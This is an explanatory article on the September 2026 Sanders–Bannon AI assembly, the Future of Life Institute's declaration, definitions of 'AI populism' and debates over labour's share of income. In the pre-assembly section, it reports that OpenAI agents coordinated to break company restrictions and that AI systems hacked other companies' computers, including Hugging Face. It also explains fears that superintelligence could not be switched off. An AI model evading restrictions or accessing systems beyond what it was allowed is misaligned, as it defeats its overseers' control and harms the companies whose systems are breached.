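# "AI populism" and the left–right opposition to AI: commentary on the Sanders–Bannon assembly

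## The Pro-Human Assembly and who commented on it

The Pro-Human Assembly was a one-day meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit advocacy group, held in Washington on 15 September 2026. Its two best-known speakers were Senator Bernie Sanders, a leading figure of the American left, and Steve Bannon, a right-wing strategist and longtime ally of President Donald Trump. Both called for curbs on AI and attacked the power of the "oligarchs" who run the technology industry. Several commentators took the pairing as a sign that anger at elites and distrust of technology companies are changing American politics. Some of this discussion uses the term "AI populism" for politics that sets ordinary people against a wealthy elite it accuses of controlling and profiting from AI.

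Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats, has twice run for their presidential nomination. In 2025 he drew crowds of thousands to speeches against what he calls an "oligarchy" in American business and politics. AI is a newer cause for him. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act*, published before the assembly, says his most noteworthy move of 2026 was to sit alone in a dark room and ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about privacy and jobs.

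Bannon was a White House strategist in Trump's first term and now hosts a podcast with a following in Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement. He has called AI one of the "most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind", and Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, considered him particularly influential in spreading that worry on the right. He has also criticised Trump's approach to overseeing AI. But he blames technology companies for the president's unwillingness to regulate it, according to Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026).

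### The Future of Life Institute and its declaration

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and chairs it. FLI often collects signatures from people who otherwise agree on little. The first signatories of its earlier statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, along with Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. In March 2026 FLI began a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation. The same month Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a form for residents to report harm from AI companion apps.

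The assembly shares its name with a document that FLI had prepared over the winter. About 90 people met to prepare it in a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, according to an account by the technology site The Verge, carried in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, MAGA commentators and progressives who had drafted Sanders to run for president. None of them had known who else was coming. The Verge dated the meeting to early January, but *Keep The Future Human* (2026), a statement for which FLI wrote the preamble, is headed "New Orleans" and dated 26–28 January, which is more likely to be right. In the preamble, FLI described a "race to replace" people, first as creators and caregivers and then in most jobs and decisions, with power passing to "unaccountable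 institutions and their machines".

FLI published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on 4 March. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34 principles in it; another count gives 33. They fall under five themes: people should stay in control of AI, power should not be concentrated in a few hands, human experience should be protected, individuals should keep their freedom to decide for themselves, and companies should answer for what they build. The endorsing organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America, but also the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Groups that campaign on the dangers of advanced systems, such as ControlAI and Pause AI, endorsed it too. Endorsing the declaration does not commit a group to opposing AI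 as such. Tegmark told AFP that the technology had "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish" and that he objected to the path its developers were on.

In April, at an event where Sanders brought together researchers from the United States and China, Tegmark called the emerging alliance a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", a phrase he said he used as a joke with his wife. It appears in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). The September pairing came after more than seven months of deliberate organising by a group with a clear goal. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about treating it as a sign of the public mood, since a well-connected host can bring two adversaries to the same podium without any change among voters.

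### The weeks before the assembly

Over the summer, several companies had trouble with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, it emerged in July that more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had got onto the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. In the same statement, the office said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their systems had hacked into other companies' computers.

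In August Sanders wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the heads of the three firms, asking them to pause development. He based his request partly on the industry's own promises. OpenAI had said that if its models ever reached a "critical" level of capability, it would "halt further development" until it had strong safeguards, and Sanders argued that this had happened. He wrote that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not.

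In early September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, the Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks, such as planning, programming and persuasion. Supporters of a ban fear that people could not correct or switch off such a system if it pursued goals its makers had not intended, so they think the only safe time to intervene is before anyone builds it. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave today's chatbots legal. Sanders has also urged Congress to ban "AI systems too powerful to control", which is a different test. A system could be too powerful to control while still being worse than people at many things, and the incidents his office cites in support of this test involve models that already exist.

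Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the bill put Sanders on the side of the "doomers", who think very advanced AI could cause a literal apocalypse. Some of the industry's own leaders have the same fear. Other people see such talk as another form of advertising for the industry and would rather politicians dealt with AI's current effects on people.

Much of the local opposition to AI concerns data centres, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computers on which companies train and run their models. A large one can draw as much electricity as a city, and residents near proposed sites worry about higher power bills, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. They also ask what the town gets in return, since a finished centre employs few people and often receives tax breaks. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting construction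 altogether. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* examines the proposal. Training an advanced model takes enormous computing power, so a halt would also slow AI development, which gives people who fear human extinction a reason to support it alongside those worried about their electricity bills.

In the week before the assembly, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and then Anthropic, said he had resigned, partly because the people building AI believe that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Sanders also convened a Senate briefing on the dangers of AI. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, named the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a safety researcher who had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI software. The site announced the briefing for 16 September, but Stan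 (2026), writing in *Hit the brakes* on the 17th, placed it in the previous week.

Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, leaders of some of the largest AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, themselves called for a slower pace. Reuters reported that AI-related shares fell around the world the following Monday. Bannon responded to the companies' change of tone by telling Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, a preview of the assembly for the news site Axios, "The Oligarchs are finally being forced to admit they've lied".

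Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, replied that a pause would hand the lead in AI to China. Members of the administration had made a similar argument against Sanders before. When he invited Chinese researchers to his April event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused him of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and said the real threat to safety was letting any other country set the global standard. The objection is strongest against a pause that only American companies observe, and both Sanders and Bannon came to the assembly with an answer to it.

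### What happened on 15 September

Several hundred people attended, according to a New York Times report that Stan cites. Curi listed others on the programme besides Sanders and Bannon, including Casar; Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican; and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had lost a congressional primary in which AI safety was the central issue. Coxon was to speak in person. The programme also included the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt and religious leaders, among them Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals.

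Some of the speakers on that list came to talk about issues other than human extinction. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, wanted elected officials to give safety as much weight as innovation. She cited as a model an agreement with Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training and gives teachers more information about how the technology works. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted children protected from both social media and AI, and she warned Congress against accepting a bad AI law in order to pass a good child-safety law. Both women hoped the issue would matter in the November midterm elections. The speakers agreed that Washington had done too little, but not necessarily on any one measure.

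Sanders and Bannon gave separate speeches, though some of the coverage suggests a closer connection. Reuters wrote in advance that they would "together" call for restrictions, and Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, wrote that they "shared a stage". But Curi also reported that Bannon took the stage after Sanders had spoken, and her account mentions no debate or conversation between them and no joint statement. On this evidence, the assembly was a case of convergence, in which separate groups reach a similar demand without acting together. An alliance would require them to coordinate on that demand, for instance through a joint bill or campaign.

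Sanders presented regulation as nonpartisan, "as American as apple pie". He said that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both Democrats and Republicans, and he called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing". Much of his case was economic. He said AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, wipe out entire professions and make it harder for young people to find work. He proposed that Trump use his summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the following week to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," he said. He also challenged the heads of AI companies to stop funding super PACs that oppose politicians who want strict rules for AI. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Sanders said that he and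 Casar would introduce their bill the next week.

Bannon shared the anger at the industry, saying that American citizens were "not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". His position on China was nearly the opposite of Sanders's. He called for the United States to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating it at home, and to cut off China's access to chips and other American technology. He expected Congress to move too slowly and argued, in remarks that Stan reported, that a slowdown was "going to have to be executive action". That would leave the decision to the president, whose grasp of the subject Sanders had just ridiculed.

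Casar told the meeting's supporters that "we are closer than ever to breaking the dam on serious AI protections". The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI. Stan reported that this followed the assembly, but did not say that the assembly caused it.

### The commentary

News reporters supplied most of the facts above, and they are the best witnesses to what happened and who said what. Their conclusions about American politics need more care, partly because some of them wrote before the speeches. Reuters called the joint billing "a sign of how concerns about AI are upending political norms" the day before either man spoke, and Curi used almost the same words that morning. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk*, also a preview, described the issue as "gaining bipartisan momentum". These judgements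 rested on the guest list. After the speeches, Barrett (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* for Scripps News, concluded only that the two agreed that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington is moving too slowly. Curi was also more guarded by the evening, writing that the speakers wanted stronger safeguards but did not necessarily agree on what those should be.

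NPR, the American public radio network, saw the pairing as a sign that distrust of technology companies is changing politics. Member stations also ran the story on their websites, so a search for coverage will turn up several copies of the same report.

Robert Reich, secretary of labor under President Bill Clinton, wrote a column about the assembly in which he concluded that economic anger is turning against AI. The value of his explanation depends on whether evidence from outside the assembly supports it.

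Two left-wing magazines, The New Republic and In These Times, likewise read the event as a sign that anger at elites is redrawing old divisions. Neither is neutral about Sanders. Before the assembly, The New Republic had called his campaign on AI "as important as anything he's ever done". In These Times, which has long covered the labour movement, published an essay by Sanders on 17 September arguing for restraints on AI. The essay is first-hand evidence of what he wants and how he hopes to win people over, but it is weak evidence that the public supports him, because he is one of the two men whose appearance the other commentators were trying to explain.

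## What "AI populism" means

Few politicians call themselves populists. Others call them that, usually as a criticism, and the word's meaning varies by region. Europeans often associate populism with hostility to immigrants, and Latin Americans with economic mismanagement. The definition in Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser's *Populism* (2017) is narrow enough to exclude many politicians and does not depend on whether one likes them. It is a good starting point for working out what "AI populism" could mean.

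### Populism in political science

According to Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser, populists see society as two uniform and hostile camps, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and believe that politics should carry out the general will of the people. They call this ideology "thin-centered" because, unlike socialism or liberalism, it doesn't include views about property, work and the state, so populists nearly always borrow those from a fuller ideology. One country can therefore have radically opposed populisms at the same time, as *Populism Revisited* observes. Sanders and Bannon could both be populists while disagreeing about China and most other things.

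Sanders and Bannon may not mean the same thing by "the people". The term can refer to the citizens as the source of political power, the common people as opposed to the well-off and well-connected, or the nation, and Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser find that populists usually mix these meanings. Sanders, who told the assembly about lost jobs and vanishing professions, emphasizes the common people. Bannon's meaning is closer to the nation, since he spoke of "American citizens" and wanted to cut the AI industry off from China.

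In this definition, the elite's fault is moral. The University of Oslo contrasts this with socialism, where the two sides differ in economic position. A demand that billionaires pay more tax is therefore populist only when the speaker adds that the billionaires are corrupt and have made decisions that belong to everyone else.

Some scholars see populism as a strategy, in which a leader tries to govern with the direct support of followers and without parties or other organisations in between. Others see it as a style, in which a politician breaks the rules of dress and polite speech to get attention and seem close to ordinary people. Mudde, in *Populism in Europe*, argues that populism is more than an instrument, so it counts as an ideology, though a limited one. The dispute matters less than it used to, because most scholars in the rival schools now accept the struggle between people and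 elite as a defining feature, according to *Populism Meets AI* (2025), a paper on measuring populism with language models.

In *What Is Populism?*, Müller (2017) defines populism more strictly. He argues that populists claim they alone represent the people and treat anyone who opposes them as not part of the people. Their message is "We are the 100 percent", whereas a protester against inequality might say "We are the 99 percent". Attacking oligarchs is not enough to meet this definition, and neither Sanders's nor Bannon's reported remarks at the assembly met it.

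### Applying the definition to AI

The writer Jasmine Sun gave the phrase an explicit definition in April 2026. For Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*, AI populism is a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted", something that billionaires make and push onto a public that does not want it. This has a people, an elite and an accusation. It has no positive demand, although the general will is central to Mudde's account. Adding one gives a definition in four parts. A claim is AI populism if it contains:

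1. a people, such as workers, residents or citizens, whom the speaker treats as one group with a common interest;
2. an elite, meaning the small and wealthy group that controls AI and profits from it, often together with the politicians it funds;
3. a charge that this elite rigs the outcome, for example by buying elections or writing its own rules, so that AI serves it at the people's expense;
4. a demand that the people decide how companies build and use AI, or whether they do so at all.

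Nothing in the list requires hostility to AI. The definition applies to claims rather than to whole people or movements, as Bart Bonikowski and Noam Gidron advised in the Comparative Politics Newsletter (2016). So Sanders can make an AI-populist argument about super PACs and then a safety argument about systems that nobody can control.

In These Times' *Tech Authoritarian Doomsayers*, published on the day of the assembly, is a fairly pure example of AI populism. It accuses Silicon Valley's "hyper-rich elite" of trying to undo democracy for profit and says "There are far more of us than them." Sanders had expressed the demand for control most directly in February, when he told reporters that his concern went beyond electricity rates, "to who will essentially control this transformative technology". He asked whether it would simply be Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and other multibillionaires, according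 to Axios' *AI's populist moment* (2026).

### Four positions that people confuse with it

AI populists and people worried about AI safety want different things. Someone worried about safety wants assurance that advanced systems will stay under control, and would be satisfied if researchers could provide it, even if the same few billionaires still owned everything. That assurance would not satisfy an AI populist. The two groups have not always got on. Sun recalls telling safety researchers in early 2025 that she was interested in AI's effects on work, and one of them answering, "I don't worry much about short-term harms." A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, is by a writer who thinks superintelligence is extremely near. The writer describes the populist movement as "happening regardless" and asks how reformers might use it,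 which implies that the writer sees it as someone else's movement.

Antitrust policy also targets powerful companies, and campaigners often combine it with AI populism. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, for example, lists corporate consolidation alongside economic injustice and "tech oligarchy" as things to fight. But an antitrust case is about competition. A court might restore competition by breaking one AI company into five, while billionaires could still control all five and the public would have had no say in what AI is for.

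Opposition to technology as such is a separate position, because a change of ownership would not resolve it. Some people object to talking to a machine when they call customer support, or to AI-made films and music, regardless of who profits. Sanders and Schneier (2026) call this the "humanist" debate in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*. (The first author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They see merit in it but think it has had little political influence, and they recommend arguing about populism and institutions instead. The journalist Brian Merchant, who has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI, also sees a fight over power. In the podcast episode *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he describes the problem as bosses using new technology as leverage over their staff.

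It can be hard to tell which of these an angry person means. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that public debate and the law both use "AI" so loosely that very different systems seem like one thing. It adds that this benefits the companies, because a general panic draws attention away from particular harms. A slogan or poll answer against "AI" is therefore poor evidence of AI populism unless we know what the person meant.

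Local objections to data centres are probably the easiest to misread, because they need not be populist. A resident who is worried about noise and water would be content if the developer built in the next county. The New Republic's *Wedge Issues* found strong opposition among both parties' voters in states such as Indiana, Texas and Ohio, where data centres have added billions of dollars to household energy bills. A complaint about higher bills is not in itself a claim about who runs the country, but it can quickly become one. Democrats in Georgia won 60 per cent of the vote against two Republican utility regulators after attacking "sweetheart deals" for Big Tech. In Michigan, Tom Leonard, a Republican candidate for governor, called for a one-year moratorium on construction and attacked "corporate welfare". Both campaigns shifted the argument from where data centres should be built to who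 had arranged the deals and who benefited from them. In March, Nathan Sanders and Schneier were already calling the local protests populist, while noting that they had not become a national movement.

### Hard cases

Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, belonged to an elite by most standards, since few people have worked at two leading AI companies. That alone would not stop him from being a populist. The line between people and elite is "moral and not situational", as Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser put it, and populists regularly make exceptions for insiders who take their side. The Austrian Freedom Party used to attack the media for defending the elite but spared the *Kronen Zeitung*, a tabloid that supported it. But Coxon's warning falls outside the definition because of its content. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, reports that he said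 the companies were not acting responsibly, which accuses an elite but does not claim that the public should be in charge.

Other people can use statements about AI to make a populist argument that the original speakers did not make. One of Senator Sanders's most popular videos on AI consists largely of clips of AI executives talking, according to Sun. The executives were making predictions about jobs and risk, but the video presents their words as evidence that a few rich men know what they are doing to everyone else and intend to continue. Merchant does not believe the warnings that AI could cause extinction, but he thinks they may also strengthen the movement against big tech.

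The Pro-Human Assembly is harder to classify, because FLI, a well-funded nonprofit, organised it and chose the speakers. Scholars who define populism as a strategy would not call it populist, since they look for a leader with a direct link to a mass following, and FLI worked through unions, churches and advocacy groups. The four-part definition does not cover funding, so money alone cannot disqualify the assembly, though it does bear on the separate question of how much public support there is. The text of the declaration is more of an obstacle. Its principle against concentrating power in a few hands is close to AI populism, but its first theme, that people should stay in control of AI, is about humans and machines. A chief executive who kept firm control of his company's systems would satisfy that theme, and an AI populist would still object to him.

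A voter can use a chatbot every day and still resent the people who own it. Sun's AI populists do not much care whether ChatGPT is useful to them, and Talking Points Memo's *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* reports that its own staff are sceptical of AI while its programmers get far more done with it. High usage figures therefore do not show that AI populism is weak. However, resentment alone does not count as AI populism, and *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, a reply to Sun, questions whether most people have formed any new worldview about AI. As its title suggests, they may be applying an existing dislike of elites to AI. This seems plausible for voters who pay little attention to politics, and it would make AI populism mainly something that politicians and writers put together from older, vaguer feelings.

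A proposal for public ownership would keep AI and change who profits from it. Senator Sanders has a plan of this kind, and it fits the definition because he presents it as a remedy for oligarchy. But public ownership alone does not make a proposal populist. President Trump has backed an idea for giving the public stakes in AI companies, according to the Financial Times' *The coming rise of anti-AI populism*. OpenAI and Anthropic have published proposals that include public wealth funds, and *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* asks whether the industry can head off American populism in this way. A company that offers the public a share of its profits is not saying that it has rigged the system, and it may not be offering any control. A dividend without a vote on what the company builds would benefit citizens but would not meet the fourth part of the definition.

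### Where the phrase came from

Economists were connecting AI with populism well before anyone used the term "AI populism". In *Computers and populism*, Levy (2018) asked whether job losses from AI would make populist politicians more attractive. He expected the losses to fall mainly on blue-collar and clerical workers, much as losses from imports and offshoring had. In his account, AI would be one more cause of the populism that already existed, and voters might well direct their anger at something other than AI.

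By August 2025, AI itself had become the expected target of populism. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whom Sun credits as one of the first to take the subject seriously, doubted that populism would break out everywhere. In *AI & Jobs*, he predicted that Democrats would run against AI and big technology companies, while Republicans would struggle to join in because they were in power and close to the industry. The forecast was reasonable, but some Republicans did join in, as Leonard's campaign shows.

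Journalists took up the language that November. Semafor ran an article headlined *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. At about the same time, Talking Points Memo suggested that AI had become a symbol of a society in which "tech lords" make all the big decisions, though it said this was a guess about what lay behind the polls. Axios was describing a "populist AI playbook" in both parties by February 2026, two months before Sun published her definition.

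Later accounts of "AI populism" focus on more educated workers than the drivers, machine operators and clerks in Levy's. New Statesman (2026) predicted in April that the most radical anger would come from graduates who find that their degrees must compete with cheap machine intelligence, and that obsolescence would radicalise them more than poverty. Jason Anastasopoulos, a scholar of public administration, suggests in an interview, ECPS's *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, that AI may bring highly skilled workers into populist movements. If they are right, the movement would recruit many people whom earlier populists counted among the elite.

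### Praise and diagnosis

The American left usually uses the phrase approvingly, or at least hopefully. Common Dreams' *Is AI the Final Populist Tipping Point?* (2026), published six days after the assembly, asked whether Democrats would embrace "the new AI-fueled economic populism" or follow "the siren song of big money". Robert Reich's column *The rise of AI populism* (2026), which appeared in The Mining Journal, a Michigan newspaper, treats AI as the leading example of a rigged system that the public is right to be angry about. This use follows a tradition among American historians, many of whom see the Populist Party of the 1890s as a democratic movement of ordinary farmers and workers. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser list that approach among the rivals to their own. Europeans have less reason to hear the word as praise. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026)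 even puts the AI companies and the populists on the same side, since both dislike institutions that limit their power.

Five weeks before the assembly, Bloomberg columnist Adrian Wooldridge saw danger in the same anger. In *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, Wooldridge (2026) argues that economic revolutions cause resentment in three ways: they upset established habits, make a few people extremely rich and leave everyone else with less control over their lives. He thinks AI does all three faster than anything before it, and that the loss of control is the worst. People increasingly learn from software that they have been turned down for a job or university place. He also thinks the technology's owners have made themselves easy to blame by predicting terrible consequences and going ahead regardless.

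Wooldridge's evidence is mostly historical. The Luddites, English textile workers whose trades were threatened by new machinery, smashed more than a thousand machines between 1811 and 1817, and the government sent as many as 14,000 troops against them. American populists raged against Rockefeller and Carnegie after the Civil War. From this he concludes that "anti-AI populism", which he says is most advanced in the United States, could split established parties, shrink the "them" in "them and us" to a very small group, and perhaps produce a new kind of terrorism.

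To show how fast AI is spreading, Wooldridge compares the four decades electricity took to reach many American homes with the months ChatGPT took to gain 100 million users. But electricity needed wires to every house, and ChatGPT's users already had the internet. The two historical cases also differ, since the Luddites broke machines and the American Populists founded a party and ran for office. The warning about violence is better supported. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, and gunmen fired at it two days later. In Indiana, someone fired 13 shots at the house of a councilman who had approved a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Sun, who reported these attacks, admits that she does not know exactly what motivated the men who targeted Altman, and a few incidents cannot show where a movement is heading.

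Wooldridge and Reich agree on much, including the enormous fortunes and the sense of powerlessness, but they differ on how politicians should respond to the anger. Reich wants politicians to take it up, while Wooldridge treats it as something leaders must handle properly to avoid rebellions. The Financial Times newsletter is closer to Wooldridge, recommending retraining and measured regulation and arguing that heavy-handed rules would reduce AI's benefits.

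Matthew Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, made a more political objection in December. In his French essay *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (2026), he calls for urgent federal safety legislation and complains that much of the American debate has instead turned into indignation at executives and at symbols such as data centres. He cites the speeches by Sanders and Bannon as a particularly clear example, and fears that the anger could bring to power people who would use AI to dominate everyone else. Botvinick works for one of the companies that the populists attack, so he has an interest in moving the conversation away from their owners. His distinction between a safety law and a campaign against oligarchs still holds, because Congress could pass the law without doing anything about the oligarchs.

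In *19 Anti-Populist Takes on AI*, the writer Alberto Romero (2025) raises a different doubt about who the elite is. He quotes the philosopher Joseph Heath, who holds that populists are rebelling against "cognitive elites" and not economic ones. Heath was writing about populism in general, so his claim may not apply to AI. If it does, the anger may extend beyond billionaires to scientists, including those who signed FLI's statements.

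## Robert Reich's argument that economic anger is turning on AI

Most news reporters only described the pairing of Sanders and Bannon, but Robert Reich tried to explain it. His column appeared in his Substack newsletter and then in The Mining Journal on 23 September 2026. He begins by claiming that the "most potent force in American politics" is fury at a system that people see as rigged against ordinary workers, and that AI has become "Exhibit A". Until recently, he says, both parties largely avoided criticising the wealthy corporate elites who funded their campaigns. Trump's Republicans instead aimed the fury at immigrants, minorities, "coastal elites" and other scapegoats, while most Democrats aimed it at Trump.

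"This may be changing," Reich writes. He thinks much of the country can now see that giant corporations are prospering while workers suffer, and he cites the record-low share of the economy that goes to wages. In his view, AI is on track to make inequality far worse because it earns billions for its backers while reducing jobs and pay.

The news site Alternet covered the column in Henderson (2026), *US reaches 'tipping point' as 'populist fury' turns on Trump*. The headline is a little misleading, since Reich says Democrats have been aiming the fury at Trump all along. He says the change is that politicians are starting to aim it at corporate wealth.

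Reich also describes the assembly loosely when he says Sanders and Bannon wanted "a stop to AI". Sanders asked for a pause on advanced systems and a ban on superintelligence, while Bannon wanted to cut the industry off from China and then regulate it. Reich is not a neutral observer either. In July, Sanders's Senate office posted on its website one of Reich's columns on AI, Reich (2026), *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, so his premises need support from people outside the campaign.

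### Anger at a rigged system

For this anger to be the strongest force in politics, it would have to be common and move more votes than party loyalty, immigration or the cost of living. The closest survey evidence is a Pew Research poll from July 2026, cited in Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, in which 76 per cent of Americans rated economic conditions as "poor" or "only fair". Discontent is clearly widespread, but "only fair" is a mild complaint, and a driver annoyed about petrol prices could give the same answer as someone who thinks billionaires have bought Congress. The rating also doesn't show what people will vote on.

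Rising prices alone could explain much of the gloom, since workers whose pay buys less have reason to be unhappy even if nobody has rigged anything. Hourly pay after inflation fell at an annual rate of 3.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Roytburg (2026), in the Fortune article *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, attributes the inflation of that spring and summer to oil.

Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, connects the public's mood with how income is divided between workers and owners. His post *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, on his Substack, econjared, quotes a calculation by Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal that hourly wages have risen 3 per cent since the end of 2019 after inflation, while profits have risen 50 per cent. Ip thinks this helps explain why people feel "glum", and Bernstein warns of a "pitchfork risk" if those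 who benefit keep blocking reform. Their argument makes Reich's premise plausible, but it relies on earnings to infer what people believe. Showing that belief in a rigged economy outweighs the others would require a survey that asked directly about it and then about voting.

### What the 52.9 per cent figure counts

Reich's main evidence is the fall in the labour share, the part of the value of output paid to workers. He writes that the percentage of "the total economy going to workers, as wages" fell from above 65 per cent in 1947 to 52.9 per cent in mid-2026, and that the rest went to investors, business owners and corporate profits.

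The number comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 6 August. By the time Reich wrote, the Bureau had lowered it to 52.8 per cent, which slightly helps his case. But he describes it inaccurately, because the series covers only nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025. It leaves out government, nonprofits, households and farms, so it doesn't count the pay of soldiers or public-school teachers.

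The series also includes employers' contributions to benefit plans and an estimate for the self-employed. The bureau cannot observe how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for his work and how much is profit from his business, so it assumes that he earns the same per hour as employees in his sector. Owners don't receive everything that remains after compensation, because some of it covers wear on equipment and some goes to the government in sales taxes and tariffs.

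Workers fare no better in figures for the whole economy. The World Socialist Web Site (2026) reported Ip's calculation that labour received 51 per cent of gross domestic income in the first quarter of 2026 and corporate profits made up 12.1 per cent. Both figures support Reich's general point. But more than a third of income is neither labour income nor corporate profit, so corporations do not necessarily gain when labour's share falls.

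The long decline in workers' share of income can disappear under a different measure. Dean Baker, of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, looks only at corporations and subtracts the cost of replacing worn-out equipment before calculating workers' share. On this basis, workers received 67.7 per cent in 1947 and 67.8 per cent in 2023. This suggests that part of the decline since 1947 reflects what firms spend on replacing equipment, which nobody receives as income. Baker's comparison ends before the latest falls, so it does not contradict the recent record low.

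Taxes distort the figures too. Bernstein cites research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who found that changes in the tax code led many owners of professional firms to take their earnings as business profit rather than salary. A surgeon who does this does the same work as before, but the statistics record less labour income. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share to such changes. Bernstein accepts this but still thinks the rest of the fall is a sign that workers have lost bargaining power.

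### How much of the fall came before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so any earlier decline in the labour share must have causes other than the AI products that people are angry about now. The table shows the labour share in nonfarm business, using a historical series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, decade averages from S&P Global (2026) and a 2025 figure from Fortune (2026).

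| Period | Labour share |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 1947 | 65.8% |
| 1980s average | 62.4% |
| 1990s average | 61.7% |
| 2017 | about 56% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 54.6% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

The value for 2017 is calculated using FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data page run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which carries the same series as an index that sets 2017 at 100. The index was 94.4 in the second quarter of 2026, and dividing 52.8 by 0.944 gives roughly 56. The total fall since 1947 is 13 percentage points, and nearly 10 of those, or about three-quarters, came by 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The bureau has revised its data since it published the 1947 figure, but its old numbers for the 1980s and 1990s almost exactly match the averages S&P Global published this year, so the revisions probably don't change the result much.

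Most of the fall in labour's share of US income came after 2000. According to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics post by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the share stayed near 63 per cent through the late twentieth century and then began a long decline, dropping especially sharply in the financial crisis. Explanations for the long decline include new technology, weaker unions, the movement of factories overseas and the rise of "superstar" firms that earn large profits with relatively few workers. Jayakumar (2026), in *Capital versus Labor Share of Income*, quotes the economist Loukas Karabarbounis, who found that by 2022 the share was at its lowest since the Great Depression.

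The decline has sped up recently, which helps Reich's argument. The index was 96.9 at the end of 2024, according to an earlier FRED snapshot, and had fallen to 93.7 by the third quarter of 2026. About half of the fall since 2017 therefore came in less than two years, during the AI investment boom. The latest value implies a labour share of just under 52.5 per cent, another record low.

However, other things besides AI changed in those two years. Bernstein gives a formula that helps to separate the causes, in which the change in the labour share equals growth in hourly pay minus inflation minus growth in productivity (output per hour). In the bureau's August release, hourly pay in nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 2.7 per cent, the price of the sector's output rose by 7.0 per cent and productivity rose by 1.4 per cent. By this formula, the labour share fell at an annual rate of 5.7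 per cent, or about 1.4 per cent in one quarter. That is enough to take it from 53.7 per cent, the first-quarter figure that GDN Online reported, to the 52.9 per cent in Reich's column.

Prices accounted for most of the change in that quarter. If companies were using AI to produce the same output with fewer workers, productivity should have grown unusually fast, but it grew more slowly than its average since 1947 of 2.1 per cent a year. AI could still have held down pay by making workers afraid to ask for more. The formula measures how fast pay grew but not the reasons, so it can't show whether this happened.

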